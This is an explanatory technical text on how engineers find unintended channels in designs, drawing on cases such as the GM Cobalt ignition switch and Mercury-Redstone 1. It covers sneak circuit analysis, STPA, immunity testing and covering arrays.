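Before most of the cars were on the road, GM's engineers knew that the key could turn by itself. Fortune (2014) reports that in 2004 some of them repeatedly stalled a moving Cobalt when the driver lightly grazed the key. In October that year someone filed an internal report that the key "may turn while driving". According to the chronology in GM's *Front Airbag Non-Deployment*, the company closed the report without action, using a code that meant the part met requirements.

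GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why the recall had taken so long. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), he told the Senate that a single engineer had approved a switch far below the specification, and that the people investigating the Cobalt did not learn of this until 2013. He also found that the engineers who looked into the stalls in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that the airbags would fail with the key in "accessory". A list of everything that lost power in that position would have shown this.

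A GM committee should have made the connection, because it brought together engineers responsible for different systems so that they could recognise when a problem in one affected another. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a March 2005 presentation to the committee with two "best solutions" to the stalls, neither of which involved improving the switch. A month earlier, GM had told its dealers, but not its customers, that drivers should remove unnecessary items from their key chains to avoid a stall.

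The engineers treated the stalls as a customer convenience issue, so they weighed each remedy against its cost. In 2005 they decided that none was "an acceptable business case". A member of Congress said at an April 2014 hearing that GM's documents put the extra cost at 57 cents (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2015). By late 2013 GM estimated that new switches for 778,563 cars would cost $41.3 million, or about $53 each.

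Valukas attributes the focus on cost to the engineers not realising that the airbags were involved. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, rejects that as an excuse. A car that stalls at speed is dangerous even if its airbags work, and the group points out that stalling has led to over 300 safety recalls. The group's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014) cites a 1976 case that GM lost on this point. The objection is strong because, although ignorance about the airbags explains why nobody investigated them, the engineers already knew enough to treat the stalls as a safety problem.

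The death count also depended on whether people saw the switch as an airbag problem or a stalling problem. By June 2014 GM had linked 13 deaths and 54 crashes to the switch, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* (2014). GM counted only deaths in which a front airbag had failed to inflate. In one crash that killed two young women, it counted one but not the other, who was sitting in the back. If the stall caused the crash, the switch contributed to both deaths. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told Congress that the company didn't have complete information.

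### What the crash records showed

The cars' computers recorded the position of the key in 22 of the 23 crashes. It was in "accessory" in 13, "off" in one and "run" in eight. The switch can't easily explain the eight crashes with the key in "run", although the airbag program was disabled in two of them. Another fault may have been to blame, or the impact may have been of a kind that should not set off the airbags. A pattern with more than one cause is harder to recognise, which may have slowed the investigation.

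Differences between model years also confused investigators. In 2006 the engineer who had approved the weak switch authorised a stronger one, with a longer plunger, but kept the same part number, so investigators who looked up the part had no sign that it had changed. GM's slides show how the reports fell.

| Model year | Cars in the US | Reports of any kind | Reports per 100,000 cars per year | Airbag reports |
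|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 140,646 | 248 | 19.6 | 11 |
| 2006 | 229,231 | 134 | 7.4 | 7 |
| 2007 | 248,137 | 22 | 1.3 | 5 |

The stronger switch probably reached the factory around November 2006, partway through the 2007 model year. It can explain some of the last drop in the table but not the first, when the rate fell by more than half without any change that GM knew of. Four of the five airbag reports for 2007 involved cars built after the presumed change, so the new switch may not have fully solved the problem. Most of the redesigned switches that Delphi tested measured 15 N·cm or less, at or below the specified minimum.

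In May 2012 GM measured the switches of 44 cars in a salvage yard and found a clear difference between the older and newer ones. The engineer told investigators that he had never changed the part. In 2013 an expert working for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt found the explanation by taking two switches apart and comparing them.

Two other GM models, the Saturn Ion and Chevrolet HHR, used the same switch but at first had almost no reports of airbag failure. GM's engineers noted that the HHR had more room for the driver's knee and that the Ion had a different steering column cover. They also noted that the Ion's computer did not record crashes when the key was in "accessory", so the crashes they were looking for would have left no record. GM later recalled 840,153 of these and related cars. GM's *Ignition Switch* (2014) lists six allegations of airbag failure in them.

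US regulators missed the connection as well. In 2007 an NHTSA official noticed a pattern of airbag failures in the Cobalt and proposed an investigation. The agency decided against it, and did so again in 2010.

### Removing the control, moving the object or stiffening the switch

Nest removed the inhibit input with an automatic update that disabled the wave feature, so movement in the room could no longer silence the alarm. Owners lost a convenience but no protection. The update reached only alarms that were online and linked to a Nest account, so other owners had to connect theirs first. A control can't be removed when people need it, as doctors do with defibrillators.

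Keeping the object away is the cheapest remedy, and it works if people follow the advice. Fedullo and Seyam (2014), two GM engineers, ran over 100 tests with a bare key or an empty key ring, including pothole strikes and extreme manoeuvres, and the key never turned by itself. A hundred successes alone would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%, but physics also supports the result. A bare key is nearly symmetrical about its axis, so its weight produces hardly any torque.

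It is hard to get people to follow such advice for years. GM also offered a plastic insert that turned the slot in the key's head into a small hole, so the ring couldn't slide to one side and pull harder on the switch. Dealers gave it to only about 500 customers. A driver who has never heard of the problem has no reason to ask for an insert or take keys off a ring.

Within limits, a stiffer switch works regardless of what the driver hangs from the key. GM estimated at one stage that new switches would cost $37.7 million for about 710,000 cars, while inserts would cost $14.2 million. Owners still had to bring their cars in, and by mid-June 2014 dealers had repaired about 177,000 of the 2.6 million recalled cars.

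Even after the repair, GM advised drivers to use only the key and ring that came with the car. Barra told Congress that GM had tested the new switch with various numbers of keys, and that heavy key chains were a problem for the whole industry. In the June hearing, published as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), a member of Congress said that three GM engineers had no idea what the 20 N·cm specification was based on. GM's advice was sensible because, by the rough calculation above, a 150-gram bunch of keys could turn a switch that met the specification if the car hit a bad pothole.

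Making a defibrillator's switch less sensitive would be harder, because the doctors' magnet has to work through the patient's tissue. The magnet that Lacour and colleagues used for comparison produces 9 mT at 3.8 centimetres, so a switch that did not respond to the 17 mT found right against the phone would not respond to the doctors' magnet at that distance either. Boston Scientific's defibrillators sound a tone when a magnet suspends them. This gives the patient a chance to move the phone, though it does not prevent the suspension.

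GM also considered leaving the switch alone and keeping the airbag computer active for a time after the key left "run". This would have protected people in a crash within seconds of the key turning, whether a knee, a heavy key ring or a pothole had moved it. The company judged it too risky for cars already on the road. Engineers who had not designed the software would have had to rewrite it, about a quarter of the computers would have needed replacing, and the sensor that detects a passenger would still have lost power. In a new car, the designers could have planned for the delay, and a mechanic could still have made the airbags safe by switching off the ignition and waiting.

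## Finding channels by analysing the design

GM's engineers could have discovered by analysing the design that the Cobalt's key controlled the airbags. Engineers have several systematic ways to search a design for such connections. These methods differ mainly in where the search begins, and most of the channels described so far are easy to miss if it begins with a broken part.

### Starting from a failed part

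Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) dates from the 1940s and is still one of the most widely used methods. The analyst lists the parts of a system, the ways each one can fail, and what each failure does to the rest of the system. Part of the list for a smoke alarm might look like this.

| Part | How it fails | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | Runs flat | No alarm in a fire |
| Horn | Wire breaks | The alarm detects smoke but makes no sound |
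| Smoke sensor | Becomes too sensitive | False alarms, so the owner may take the battery out |
| Silence button | Sticks down | The alarm stays silent |

The last row resembles the problem with Nest Protect, an alarm that people could silence by accident during a fire. But the alarm's motion sensor was working, so a list of failures would not include that problem. SaRS, a British society for safety and reliability engineers, likewise says that "sneaks", its term for unexpected paths through a system, do not result from failures and that FMEA will not necessarily find them.

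The analyst also usually considers one failure at a time, because the combinations soon become unmanageable. A device with 500 parts that can each fail in three ways needs 1,500 rows to cover single failures and over 1.1 million to cover every pair. Leaving out the pairs is reasonable if failures are independent, since two failures that each have a one in 10,000 chance coincide only once in 100 million. In Toyota's cars, however, one leak could short two circuits at once.

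FMEA can still reveal what a channel would do, because a failure often has the same effect whatever caused it. An analyst who writes "gives the wrong output" next to a chip then works out what the wrong output could do, and the answer is the same whether a defect or a camera flash caused it.

### Sneak circuits

NASA's *Sneak Circuit Analysis Guideline for Electro-Mechanical Systems* (1995) defines a sneak circuit as a hidden path that causes an unwanted function or blocks a wanted one even though every component works properly. The definition covers both safety systems that activate when they shouldn't and those that fail to act when they should.

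The method comes from the Apollo programme. NASA worried that sneak circuits could destroy equipment and endanger astronauts, and in early 1968 a team began searching the spacecraft's wiring for them. Boeing's *Sneak Circuit Analysis Handbook* (1970) reports that the team had no accurate definition of a sneak circuit when it started. It built a list of clues by noticing which arrangements of switches and wires kept causing trouble. After about two years it had found over 60 sneak circuits, and changing the crew's procedures could prevent most of them.

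### The Mercury-Redstone 1 launch

On 21 November 1960 NASA tried to launch Mercury-Redstone 1, an uncrewed test of the rocket and capsule that would later carry the first American into space. According to *MR-1*, part of NASA's history of the project, the engine ignited at 9 a.m. and stopped almost at once. The rocket rose four or five inches at most, wobbled, and settled back on its fins.

The escape tower, a small rocket designed to pull the capsule away from a failing booster, then flew off without the capsule. It climbed 4,000 feet and landed about 400 yards away. Three seconds after the tower fired, the capsule began to release its parachutes, and the main and reserve parachutes fell down beside the booster.

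The capsule had responded correctly to the signal it received, which indicated that the engine had finished its burn and shut down normally. After a normal burn, the capsule no longer needs its escape tower and discards it. The parachutes presumably opened because a capsule at low altitude without its tower should be descending. An astronaut on board would have been sitting on a fuelled rocket with no means of escape. The rocket's self-destruct system stayed armed overnight until its battery ran down, and NASA worried that a strong wind could catch the hanging parachute and topple the rocket.

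Two days later George Low, a NASA official, reported that the probable cause was a plug in the rocket's tail. The plug had two prongs, and as the rocket rose, one came out about half an inch before the other. If this happened while the rocket was not electrically grounded, a relay could close and send the signal for a normal engine cutoff. On this launch the second prong came out 21 milliseconds after the first, which was apparently just long enough for the relay to close.

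Military Redstone missiles had flown without this problem, which Low attributed to their lower weight. A lighter rocket accelerates faster, so its prongs separate closer together in time. A rocket that starts from rest with steady acceleration *a* reaches height *x* in time √(2*x*/*a*), so the time between two given heights is proportional to 1/√*a*. If the missile accelerated twice as fast, its prongs would separate about 15 milliseconds apart instead of 21, and a relay that needed 18 milliseconds to close would stay open. The figures of 15 and 18 are illustrative. When Low wrote, NASA had not yet confirmed the theory by testing.

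Prelaunch checks could not reveal the fault because a rocket on the pad is connected to electrical ground, and the fault affected the relay only in the instant after that connection broke.

### How a safety wire completed the circuit

Boeing's first example is an unnamed rocket with the same kind of flaw. One relay coil starts the engine and another stops it, and both connect to ground through the same plug. The other end of the stop coil connects through a second plug to an abort switch. Until someone operates the switch, it grounds that end too, so that stray voltages can't stop the engine. With both ends grounded, no current flows through the coil.

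If the first plug comes out before the second, the current from the start coil loses its usual way to ground. It takes the only path left, which runs backwards through the stop coil to the abort switch. For a supply of *V* volts and coils with resistances *R*₁ (start) and *R*₂ (stop), the voltage across the stop coil becomes

*V* × *R*₂/(*R*₁ + *R*₂).

With a 28-volt supply and two equal coils, the stop coil would get 14 volts. Most simple relays respond to current in either direction, so that could easily be enough to operate it and cause the kind of accidental shutdown the connection was meant to prevent.

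A diode, which lets current through in only one direction, would block this path. NASA instead gave the Redstone a ground cable long enough to stay connected until every plug was out. It also changed the circuit so that a cutoff signal could not reach the capsule during the first 130 seconds of thrust (a normal burn lasted 140). That change alone would have kept the tower and parachutes in place, but the engine would still have stopped.

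### Reducing a circuit to patterns

The flaw is easy to understand in a drawing with two coils and two plugs. The drawings for a real spacecraft may spread the same wires over many sheets, each showing one box or one cable. Sneak circuit analysis therefore starts by redrawing the circuit.

1. The analyst collects the drawings and wiring lists for the equipment as the factory actually built it.
2. The analyst redraws the circuit as a "network tree", with power at the top and ground at the bottom. The tree shows only the power sources, switches, diodes, loads and the points where they connect. A plug that separates in normal use counts as a switch.
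3. At first the analyst treats every switch as closed in all its positions at once, so that the tree shows every path current could take. Combinations that can't occur come out later.
4. The analyst matches each junction to one of a few standard patterns and works through a list of questions for that pattern.

NASA lists five patterns. The simplest is a single line from power to ground. In a "power dome", several power sources feed one junction. In a "ground dome", one junction has several routes to ground, and a third dome combines the two. The fifth pattern looks like the letter H, and current can flow either way through its crossbar, depending on which switches are closed. The stop coil in Boeing's example is the crossbar of an H. The H pattern accounts for almost half of the critical sneak circuits, and its list has more than 60 questions.

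Some of the questions concern current, such as whether the switches can connect two batteries of different voltages, or whether two controls can give opposite commands at the same time. Others concern what people will believe. Boeing gives the example of a lamp that lights when either of two valves is closed, so an operator can't tell from the lamp whether both are closed. Another example is a circuit breaker whose label mentions only one of the things it powers. The "accessory" position on the Cobalt's ignition was a similar case, since a driver couldn't tell from the word that the airbags were off.

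The lists of questions save a lot of work. A circuit with 30 two-way switches has over a billion possible combinations of positions, far too many to test one by one. AIAA's *Performance-Based Sneak Circuit Analysis (SCA) Requirements* (2009), a US aerospace standard, explains that the analyst instead applies the questions to a model containing every possible connection. The standard recommends the method as a complement to simulation and testing, which can overlook problems that appear only in unexpected modes of operation.

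The method is still expensive, and NASA advises using it only where the potential for a hazard is high. NASA also warns that the contractor who does the work may own the list of clues, making it harder for others to learn from the list. *Sneak circuit analysis of instrumentation and control systems*, a paper in NASA's archive, considered the technique particularly suitable for industrial controls. But Gregory (2017), in *Sneak Path Analysis*, regrets that safety engineers have not universally adopted a later version.

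### Starting from a command

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) in the 2000s. She argued that many accidents happen because parts that work correctly interact in an unsafe way. The analyst first decides which losses to prevent, then draws a diagram of who or what controls what, including the information each controller receives. The next step is to list the commands, known as control actions, and ask of each one when it would be dangerous

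- if someone or something gives it,
- if nobody gives it,
- if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order,
- if it lasts too long or stops too soon.

The command that silences a smoke alarm can be dangerous in all four ways.

| Problem with the command | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Given | The alarm receives the command during a real fire | People in other rooms stay asleep |
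| Not given | The owner can't silence the alarm after burning toast | The owner removes the battery and forgets to put it back |
| Mistimed | Someone silences the alarm before checking where the smoke is coming from | A fire in another room has longer to grow |
| Too long | The silence continues while the smoke gets thicker | The alarm sounds after the way out is blocked |
| Too short | The alarm starts again before the smoke from the toast has cleared | The owner removes the battery after all |

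The analyst then looks for ways each situation could arise. For the first row, someone might press the button by mistake, or the alarm might register a command nobody meant to give. With a button, the second might require a short circuit. With an alarm that detects waving, movement is enough, and people move a lot during a fire. The analyst can therefore find the reason for the Nest recall without assuming that any part is broken.

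The table also suggests that the silence should end by itself after a few minutes and that thick smoke should override it. The override would help even if nobody had thought of people waving at smoke, because it limits the damage from any accidental command.

STPA would have suited the Cobalt as well. If the engineers had treated "switch off the airbag computer" as a command, they would have had to ask when it would be dangerous. An obvious answer is while the car is moving, so they would next have asked what could turn the key then. They already knew that a driver could turn the key by grazing it.

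### Starting from the circumstances of use

Carmakers faced a similar problem with automatic braking and other driver assistance. Their main standard for electronic faults, ISO 26262, covers parts that malfunction, but a camera can mistake a shadow for an obstacle without malfunctioning. ISO 21448, whose current edition dates from 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It applies to hazards caused by a design or specification that isn't good enough for the situation, and to misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee.

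The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car brakes correctly for a stopped lorry | The engineers know that the shadow of a bridge can make the car brake |
| **Unknown** | The car copes with a road layout that nobody considered | The shadow has the same effect, but nobody has noticed |

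Engineers have to find a hazardous scenario before they can change the design to make it safe, so they keep searching until they have enough evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low. Nobody can count the hazardous scenarios that remain unknown, so deciding when to stop is always a judgement, and engineers under pressure to finish may stop too early.

Much of the search is for what the standard calls triggering conditions, which are specific features of a scenario that set off a hazardous reaction by exposing a weakness in the system. When a car brakes for the shadow of a bridge, the shadow is the triggering condition, and the weakness is that the software can't always tell a dark patch of road from a solid object.

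The engineers can start their search with a known weakness of the camera and ask what on a road would look both dark and solid, or they can start with ordinary driving (low sun, tunnels, wet roads, steel plates over roadworks) and ask how the camera would respond to each condition. The second approach is useful when nobody suspects a weakness. It can also uncover conditions that stop a system from acting, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes at night.

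### Haddam Neck and the four methods

An FMEA of the fire panel at Haddam Neck would have included the chip that the camera flash disturbed. An analyst who asked what would happen if its output were wrong might have found that both the one-minute delay and the release depended on the chip, and recommended a separate timer. But the analysis would probably have attributed the wrong output to a defect or a power surge, so nobody would have thought to cover the chip's window.

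Classic sneak circuit analysis would most likely have found nothing, because wiring drawings don't show light from the room as a connection. Later definitions are wider. ECSS (1997), a European space standard, includes unexpected paths for mass, energy or data as well as current. This covers a flash of light, but the analyst would still have to add the light's path to the model before asking any questions about it.

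An analyst using STPA would have asked when releasing the gas would be dangerous, and one of the first answers would have been "before the minute is up". The right next question is what could make the panel release the gas that early. STPA does not supply the answer, and an analyst with a background in electronics would probably have thought of electrical noise first.

The search for triggering conditions in ISO 21448 comes closest to finding this channel. The standard is for road vehicles and appeared 25 years after the discharge, but its approach works for a fire panel. A list of ordinary circumstances would include maintenance with the cabinet door open, which lets in light. Someone who then asked which parts respond to light could have found the answer in the chip makers' advice to cover the chip's window.

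This ranking relies on hindsight. The question that leads to a camera flash is easy to find when one already knows about the flash, but the same list of circumstances would have included dozens of others that turned out to be harmless. Boeing's count of 60 sneak circuits covers only one method, so it can't show which method finds the most either. A fair comparison would give the same design to separate teams who don't know its history, have each use a different method, and then check how many of the hazards they found were real.

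Using more than one method makes sense because each has a different starting point. Bowles and Bonnell argue in *Combining sneak circuit analysis and failure modes and effects analysis* that the two techniques have complementary goals and together give a more comprehensive analysis than either does alone. Much of the work overlaps, since both can use the same model of the circuit.

The most serious objection to all four methods is that analysts can only find what they can imagine. Lochbaum doubted that anyone at Haddam Neck would have predicted the effect of a flash, and a blank space on a form headed "causes" would not have changed that. Lists of questions drawn from past accidents help somewhat, because they let an analyst use what others have discovered. The questions about the H pattern would lead an engineer who had never heard of Mercury-Redstone 1 to check what happens when one plug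 comes out before another. Anyone who knows about Haddam Neck would think to ask whether light can reach a chip, but nothing on such a list would have suggested a spider in a car's drain hose before it happened.

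## Finding channels by testing and from incident reports

Analysing a design only covers causes that someone thinks of. In a test, engineers can apply a disturbance and watch what happens without knowing why the device might respond to it. They still have to choose which disturbances to apply, and accident reports are one of the main ways to learn which ones they left out.

### An immunity test, step by step

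An immunity test exposes equipment to a disturbance of stated strength and checks whether it still works. For radio waves, tests of civilian products often follow the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61000-4-3, and tests of US military equipment follow MIL-STD-461, whose current edition is the US Department of Defense's *Requirements for the Control of Electromagnetic Interference Characteristics of Subsystems and Equipment* (2026).

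One of its procedures uses a reverberation chamber, a metal room whose walls reflect radio waves. A rotating paddle changes the pattern of reflections, so the strong spots in the field move and reach the equipment from many directions.

1. The engineers measure how strong a field each watt of transmitter power produces in the chamber.
2. They install the equipment on a surface like the one it will have in use, attach its cables and switch it on.
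3. They tune the transmitter to the lowest frequency of the test and make its signal switch on and off 1,000 times a second.
4. They set the power that gives the required field and turn the paddle through a full circle, pausing at each of at least 50 positions at the lowest frequencies and 12 at the highest.
5. They move to the next frequency and repeat, until they have covered the whole range.
6. If the equipment misbehaves, they look for the weakest field that still causes the problem.

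The switching in step 3 makes a fault easier to notice. A constant radio signal produces a steady offset in a circuit, which can look like a slightly different reading. An offset that comes and goes 1,000 times a second stands out more, and it is closer to what a real transmitter carrying speech or data would produce.

Engineers measure a field's strength in volts per metre (V/m). The military standard requires as little as 5 V/m for equipment inside a submarine and 200 V/m for safety-critical equipment in an aircraft. ATEC's *IEC 61000-4-3*, a page from a supplier of test equipment, lists the basic civilian levels as 1, 3, 10 and 30 V/m. Since the offset grows with the square of the field, a circuit has 400 times the offset at 200 V/m that it has at 10 V/m.

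A simple formula relates these levels to everyday life. A transmitter with a power of *P* watts that radiates equally in all directions produces, at a distance of *d* metres, a field of about

*E* = √(30*P*)/*d* volts per metre.

A 5-watt handheld radio produces a field of about 12 V/m at one metre. The field exceeds 3 V/m within about 4 metres, 10 V/m within 1.2 metres and 30 V/m within 40 centimetres. A device that passed an immunity test at 3 V/m could still fail when a technician used a radio on the other side of a small room.

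To pass, equipment has to keep working within the tolerances of its own specification, so whether a brief false alarm counts as a failure depends on the product. Under the civilian standard, the committee responsible for each type of product decides whether to require the test, how strong the field should be and what counts as passing. IEC (2020) limits the method to transmitters that are not close to the equipment and leaves nearby ones to a separate standard, IEC 61000-4-39. It warns that the simulation is not exact enough to predict the size of an effect. The method's main purpose is to let different laboratories get the same result.

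In another of the military tests, a clamp around a cable feeds a disturbance directly into it. Some laboratories clamp several bundles of cables at once to save time, which probably weakens the disturbance in each. According to In Compliance's *MIL-STD-461H*, a review by a member of the group that prepared the standard, the 2026 edition added the word "single" to stop this.

### Disturbances missing from the list

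An immunity test finds only sensitivities to the disturbances it applies. The vacuum cleaner that shut off a data unit on Spacelab in 1985 had never been through such a test, presumably because nobody expected the crew to use a vacuum cleaner other than the laboratory's own. Leach and Alexander write that the crew should not have used it in the laboratory, but the crew had no obvious reason to know that.

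The same type of data unit also shut down during ground checks whenever someone switched other equipment on or off. The test setup was at fault because the ground power supply did not reproduce the capacitance of the Shuttle's fuel cells, meaning their ability to store charge and smooth out brief dips in voltage. When engineers added the right capacitance, the shutdowns during power-up stopped. NASA then introduced a test requirement to make sure that experiments would not shut off the units, though such a requirement can only protect against equipment that somebody submits for testing.

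Testing with all the ordinary things in place can reveal overlooked channels. Before a Shuttle flight in 1994, scientists studying the spine in weightlessness noticed interference in their laboratory and worried that it would recur in orbit. NASA's specialists designed a worst-case test and traced the interference to a portable fluorescent light. The remedy was a change in the operating procedures.

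The Raspberry Pi 2, the small computer that restarted when photographed with a flash, had a similar gap in its testing. "Flash photography wasn't in the test program for Pi 2," the company's head, Eben Upton, told the hobbyist magazine Make. According to Make's *Is The New Raspberry Pi 2 Camera Shy?*, few people outside the company had handled the board before its launch. An owner found the problem within about a week of the launch.

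Testing one frequency at a time also misses faults that need two signals at once, like the false engine cutoff that reached a Saturn rocket from its neighbour's transmitter. The civilian standard has described tests with several simultaneous signals since 2020. These take much longer, because 100 frequencies need only 100 single tests but form 4,950 pairs.

Some of a test's omissions are deliberate. The military standard requires laboratories to clear the chamber of unnecessary people, desks and cable racks, since any object in the room can change the field. This makes the results easier to repeat but the chamber less like the room where people will use the equipment.

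### The searchlights at Cape Kennedy

When something unexpected has already happened, engineers can work backwards from the effect. Before a Saturn rocket launch at the Kennedy Space Center, the receivers for the rocket's self-destruct command picked up a weak, intermittent signal from somewhere in the area. NASA's interference specialists first considered mixing between transmitters, which had caused trouble with an earlier Saturn. They investigated every radio station and mobile transmitter in the area, but none was producing the signal.

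The specialists worked through the night. Then the signal suddenly stopped. Soon afterwards, one of them stepped out of the test equipment trailer and saw that day had broken and the searchlights around the rocket were off. He asked for them to be switched back on, and the signal returned.

The lamps were carbon arcs, which make light by passing a large current through the gap between two carbon rods. An arc also gives off radio noise across a wide range of frequencies. The curved reflectors behind the lamps, meant to direct the light onto the rocket, also directed the radio noise at its antennas.

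Nobody had suspected the searchlights because the specialists were looking for transmitters. The signal disappeared at dawn, but this was only a clue because many other things change at dawn, including the temperature and the staff on shift. Switching the lamps back on isolated their effect from those other changes.

Leach and Alexander mention only one such switch. An unrelated signal that is present half the time will match a single switch by chance one time in two, but will match ten switches in random order only one time in 1,024. The order should be random because a nearby machine running on a regular cycle could match a regular pattern. The searchlight explanation also rests on physics, since arc lamps are known to produce radio noise and these pointed straight at the antennas.

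Testers can find the source of an unintended input by switching each suspected source on and off. They can find the sensitive part by covering one part at a time, as the testers at Haddam Neck did when they put tape and foil over a chip's window. Neither method works well on an effect too rare to reproduce, such as a particle from space striking one bit of memory.

### Covering many combinations in few runs

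Many channels work only when two conditions hold at once. At Haddam Neck, for example, someone had to open the cabinet before a flash could reach the chip. Testing each condition alone would miss such a channel, but testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Ten factors with three settings each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and testing them around the clock at ten minutes per run would take over 13 months.

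A covering array is a much shorter list of runs in which every pair of settings appears at least once. The following array covers four factors of a fire panel, each with two settings.

| Run | Cabinet door | Camera flash | Radio nearby | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Closed | No | Off | Mains |
| 2 | Closed | Yes | On | Battery |
| 3 | Open | No | On | Battery |
| 4 | Open | Yes | Off | Battery |
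| 5 | Open | Yes | On | Mains |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of their settings. Runs 4 and 5 have a flash with the door open, so either could have revealed the problem at Haddam Neck. Testing every combination of all the settings would take 16 runs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) confirms that five is the fewest that can cover all the pairs.

The saving grows with the number of factors. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and with three settings per factor, each pair has nine combinations, for 405 in total. Each run covers 45 of them, so at least nine runs are needed. Some combinations will inevitably be repeated across runs, and *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) gives 14 as the smallest number of runs that works. Those 14 runs would take under two and a half hours.

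Testing every pair of settings can miss faults that need three conditions at once. In the table above, no run has the panel on battery power with the door closed and no flash, so the tests would miss a fault that needed all three. Covering every triple of settings for the four factors takes eight runs. For ten factors with two settings each, 13 runs can cover every triple, compared with 1,024 for every combination.

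How many factors to test in combination depends on how many factors real failures involve. NIST has studied this in software since 1999. Kuhn reports in *Our Research Program* that failures in medical device software involved one to four variables, and that almost none of the thousands of failures reported across many fields involved more than six. For a web server described in LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, a single value, such as a file name that was too long, caused about 40% of failures. Pairs of values caused another 30%, and three or fewer factors accounted for almost 90%.

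NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls tests of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", but acknowledges that they may miss some defects. The evidence from explained failures is also biased, because a failure that needs eight conditions at once will be rare and very hard to diagnose, and is therefore less likely to be included.

The results may not carry over well to physical channels. Software usually does the same thing every time it gets the same input, so one run per combination can be enough. But the fire panel in Idaho released its gas only about 3% of the time when the power failed. Engineers would need to repeat each run about 100 times to have a 95% chance of catching a fault like that. This would turn 14 runs into 1,400, which would still take only about ten days.

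A covering array also can't include a factor that nobody has listed, as a camera flash might well have been before Haddam Neck.

### The rule of three

If a device passes every test, it may still fail occasionally. Suppose it fails in a fraction *p* of trials and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a perfect record is the one at which this chance falls to 5%. For small *p*, the equation (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

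*p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the true rate were higher, a perfect record would occur less than one time in 20.

The limit applies only to the conditions the trials sampled. Suppose a fire panel releases its gas whenever a flash goes off while the cabinet door is open, and the door is open 1% of the time. If engineers fire 300 flashes with the door closed, the panel will pass every test, and the engineers will learn nothing about what happens when the door is open. If they instead fire the 300 flashes at random moments in the panel's working life, about three will probably go off while the door is open, and the chance of missing the fault is only about 5%.

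The rule also means that rarer faults take more trials to rule out. Setting an upper limit of one in 1,000 on a fault's rate takes 3,000 trials, and a limit of one in a million takes three million. Makers rarely test a product millions of times, but customers may together use it that often in the first month, so people often discover rare channels by accident.

### Learning from incidents

Reporting an accident can prevent another elsewhere if the right people hear about it. Nuclear plants in the United States send written reports of significant events to the NRC. Haddam Neck sent its report 29 days after the camera flash, and the NRC sent its notice to all the other plants 84 days after that. Plants did not have to reply to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-82* (1997), but federal rules require them to take such notices into account, where practical, when they evaluate their maintenance.

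The notice about the camera flash was one of 91 that year. At least one other title in the NRC's *Information Notices* describes a channel of this kind, a ventilation system that had an "unanticipated effect" on tank level readings. Another notice, issued four days before the one on the camera flash, concerned deficiencies in failure modes and effects analyses of control systems. Most of the others dealt with more conventional problems, such as corrosion and weld flaws, so a busy engineer could easily have skipped the one about photography.

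Incident reports are more useful when someone looks for patterns in them. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 83-41* (1983) came from a review that found many reports of fire-suppression systems going off automatically. Any one plant would have had few such events, so its staff could have taken them for bad luck. In a later summary of 30 such activations, NRC staff found that 18 had affected a safety system. Sixteen of these affected only one of two redundant sets of equipment, and the other two affected both. The NRC published the lessons from its full study in 1994, 11 years after the first notice.

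Airlines and hospitals had reporting schemes too, and Leach and Alexander published counts of the reports in 1995. In the 29 aviation reports that seemed to involve definite interference from passengers' devices, crews suspected mobile phones eight times and laptops five times. Navigation equipment was affected in 25 of the 29. Most of the reports about medical equipment involved radio waves, but ten involved static electricity and six magnetic fields.

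Both schemes missed cases. In February 1993 a passenger's CD player reportedly disrupted the autopilot of a DC-10 during its final approach, and the aircraft veered off course until the pilot took over. The event was well known, but the aviation database had no record of it, so the database probably lacks most minor cases too.

Even an incomplete database is useful, because one well-documented report is enough to establish that a channel exists, and engineers can then add it to their tests. After an F-16 crashed near a powerful Voice of America transmitter, investigators found that the aircraft's electronic flight controls were sensitive to strong radio fields. According to Leach and Alexander, the crash was one reason the FAA began requiring protection against such fields when it certifies aircraft.

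### When a test result expires

A test result applies to the device and surroundings tested, and both can change later. Many implanted defibrillators passed their tests before phones contained rings of strong magnets. The ambulance whose radio shut down a defibrillator once had a metal roof, and the defibrillator might have worked there for years if nobody had replaced the roof with fibreglass.

The military standard requires equipment below deck to withstand 10 V/m between 2 and 30 megahertz in a metal ship, but 50 V/m in a ship with a non-metallic hull. By the square law, a circuit's offset could be 25 times as large in the non-metallic ship, so a certificate for the metal ship would be little use there.

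The surface under the equipment can affect test results. Laboratories have traditionally placed equipment on a copper sheet, but many newer vehicles use carbon composites, which typically have about 2,000 times the electrical resistivity of aluminium. The Department of Defense reports that limited tests on copper and on composite gave somewhat different results. It therefore tells laboratories to copy the real installation where they can.

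A new device can also expose an old weakness in the system around it. When engineers gave the B-52 bomber's autopilot new electronics to keep the aircraft steady, using the high-frequency radio moved all the control surfaces on the tail without a command. The existing wiring had always picked up the radio signal, but nothing connected to it had been sensitive enough to respond.

Unintended inputs can appear when people take the same equipment somewhere new. The US Army did not routinely fly near large transmitters when it ordered the Black Hawk helicopter. It later identified several hundred transmitters around the world that could cause problems, and told pilots how far to stay away. Satellites can't avoid transmitters as easily. The NOAA-12 weather satellite, launched in May 1991, registered commands that nobody had sent when it passed over Europe, where there was heavy commercial radio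 traffic. Controllers on the ground had to cancel those commands.

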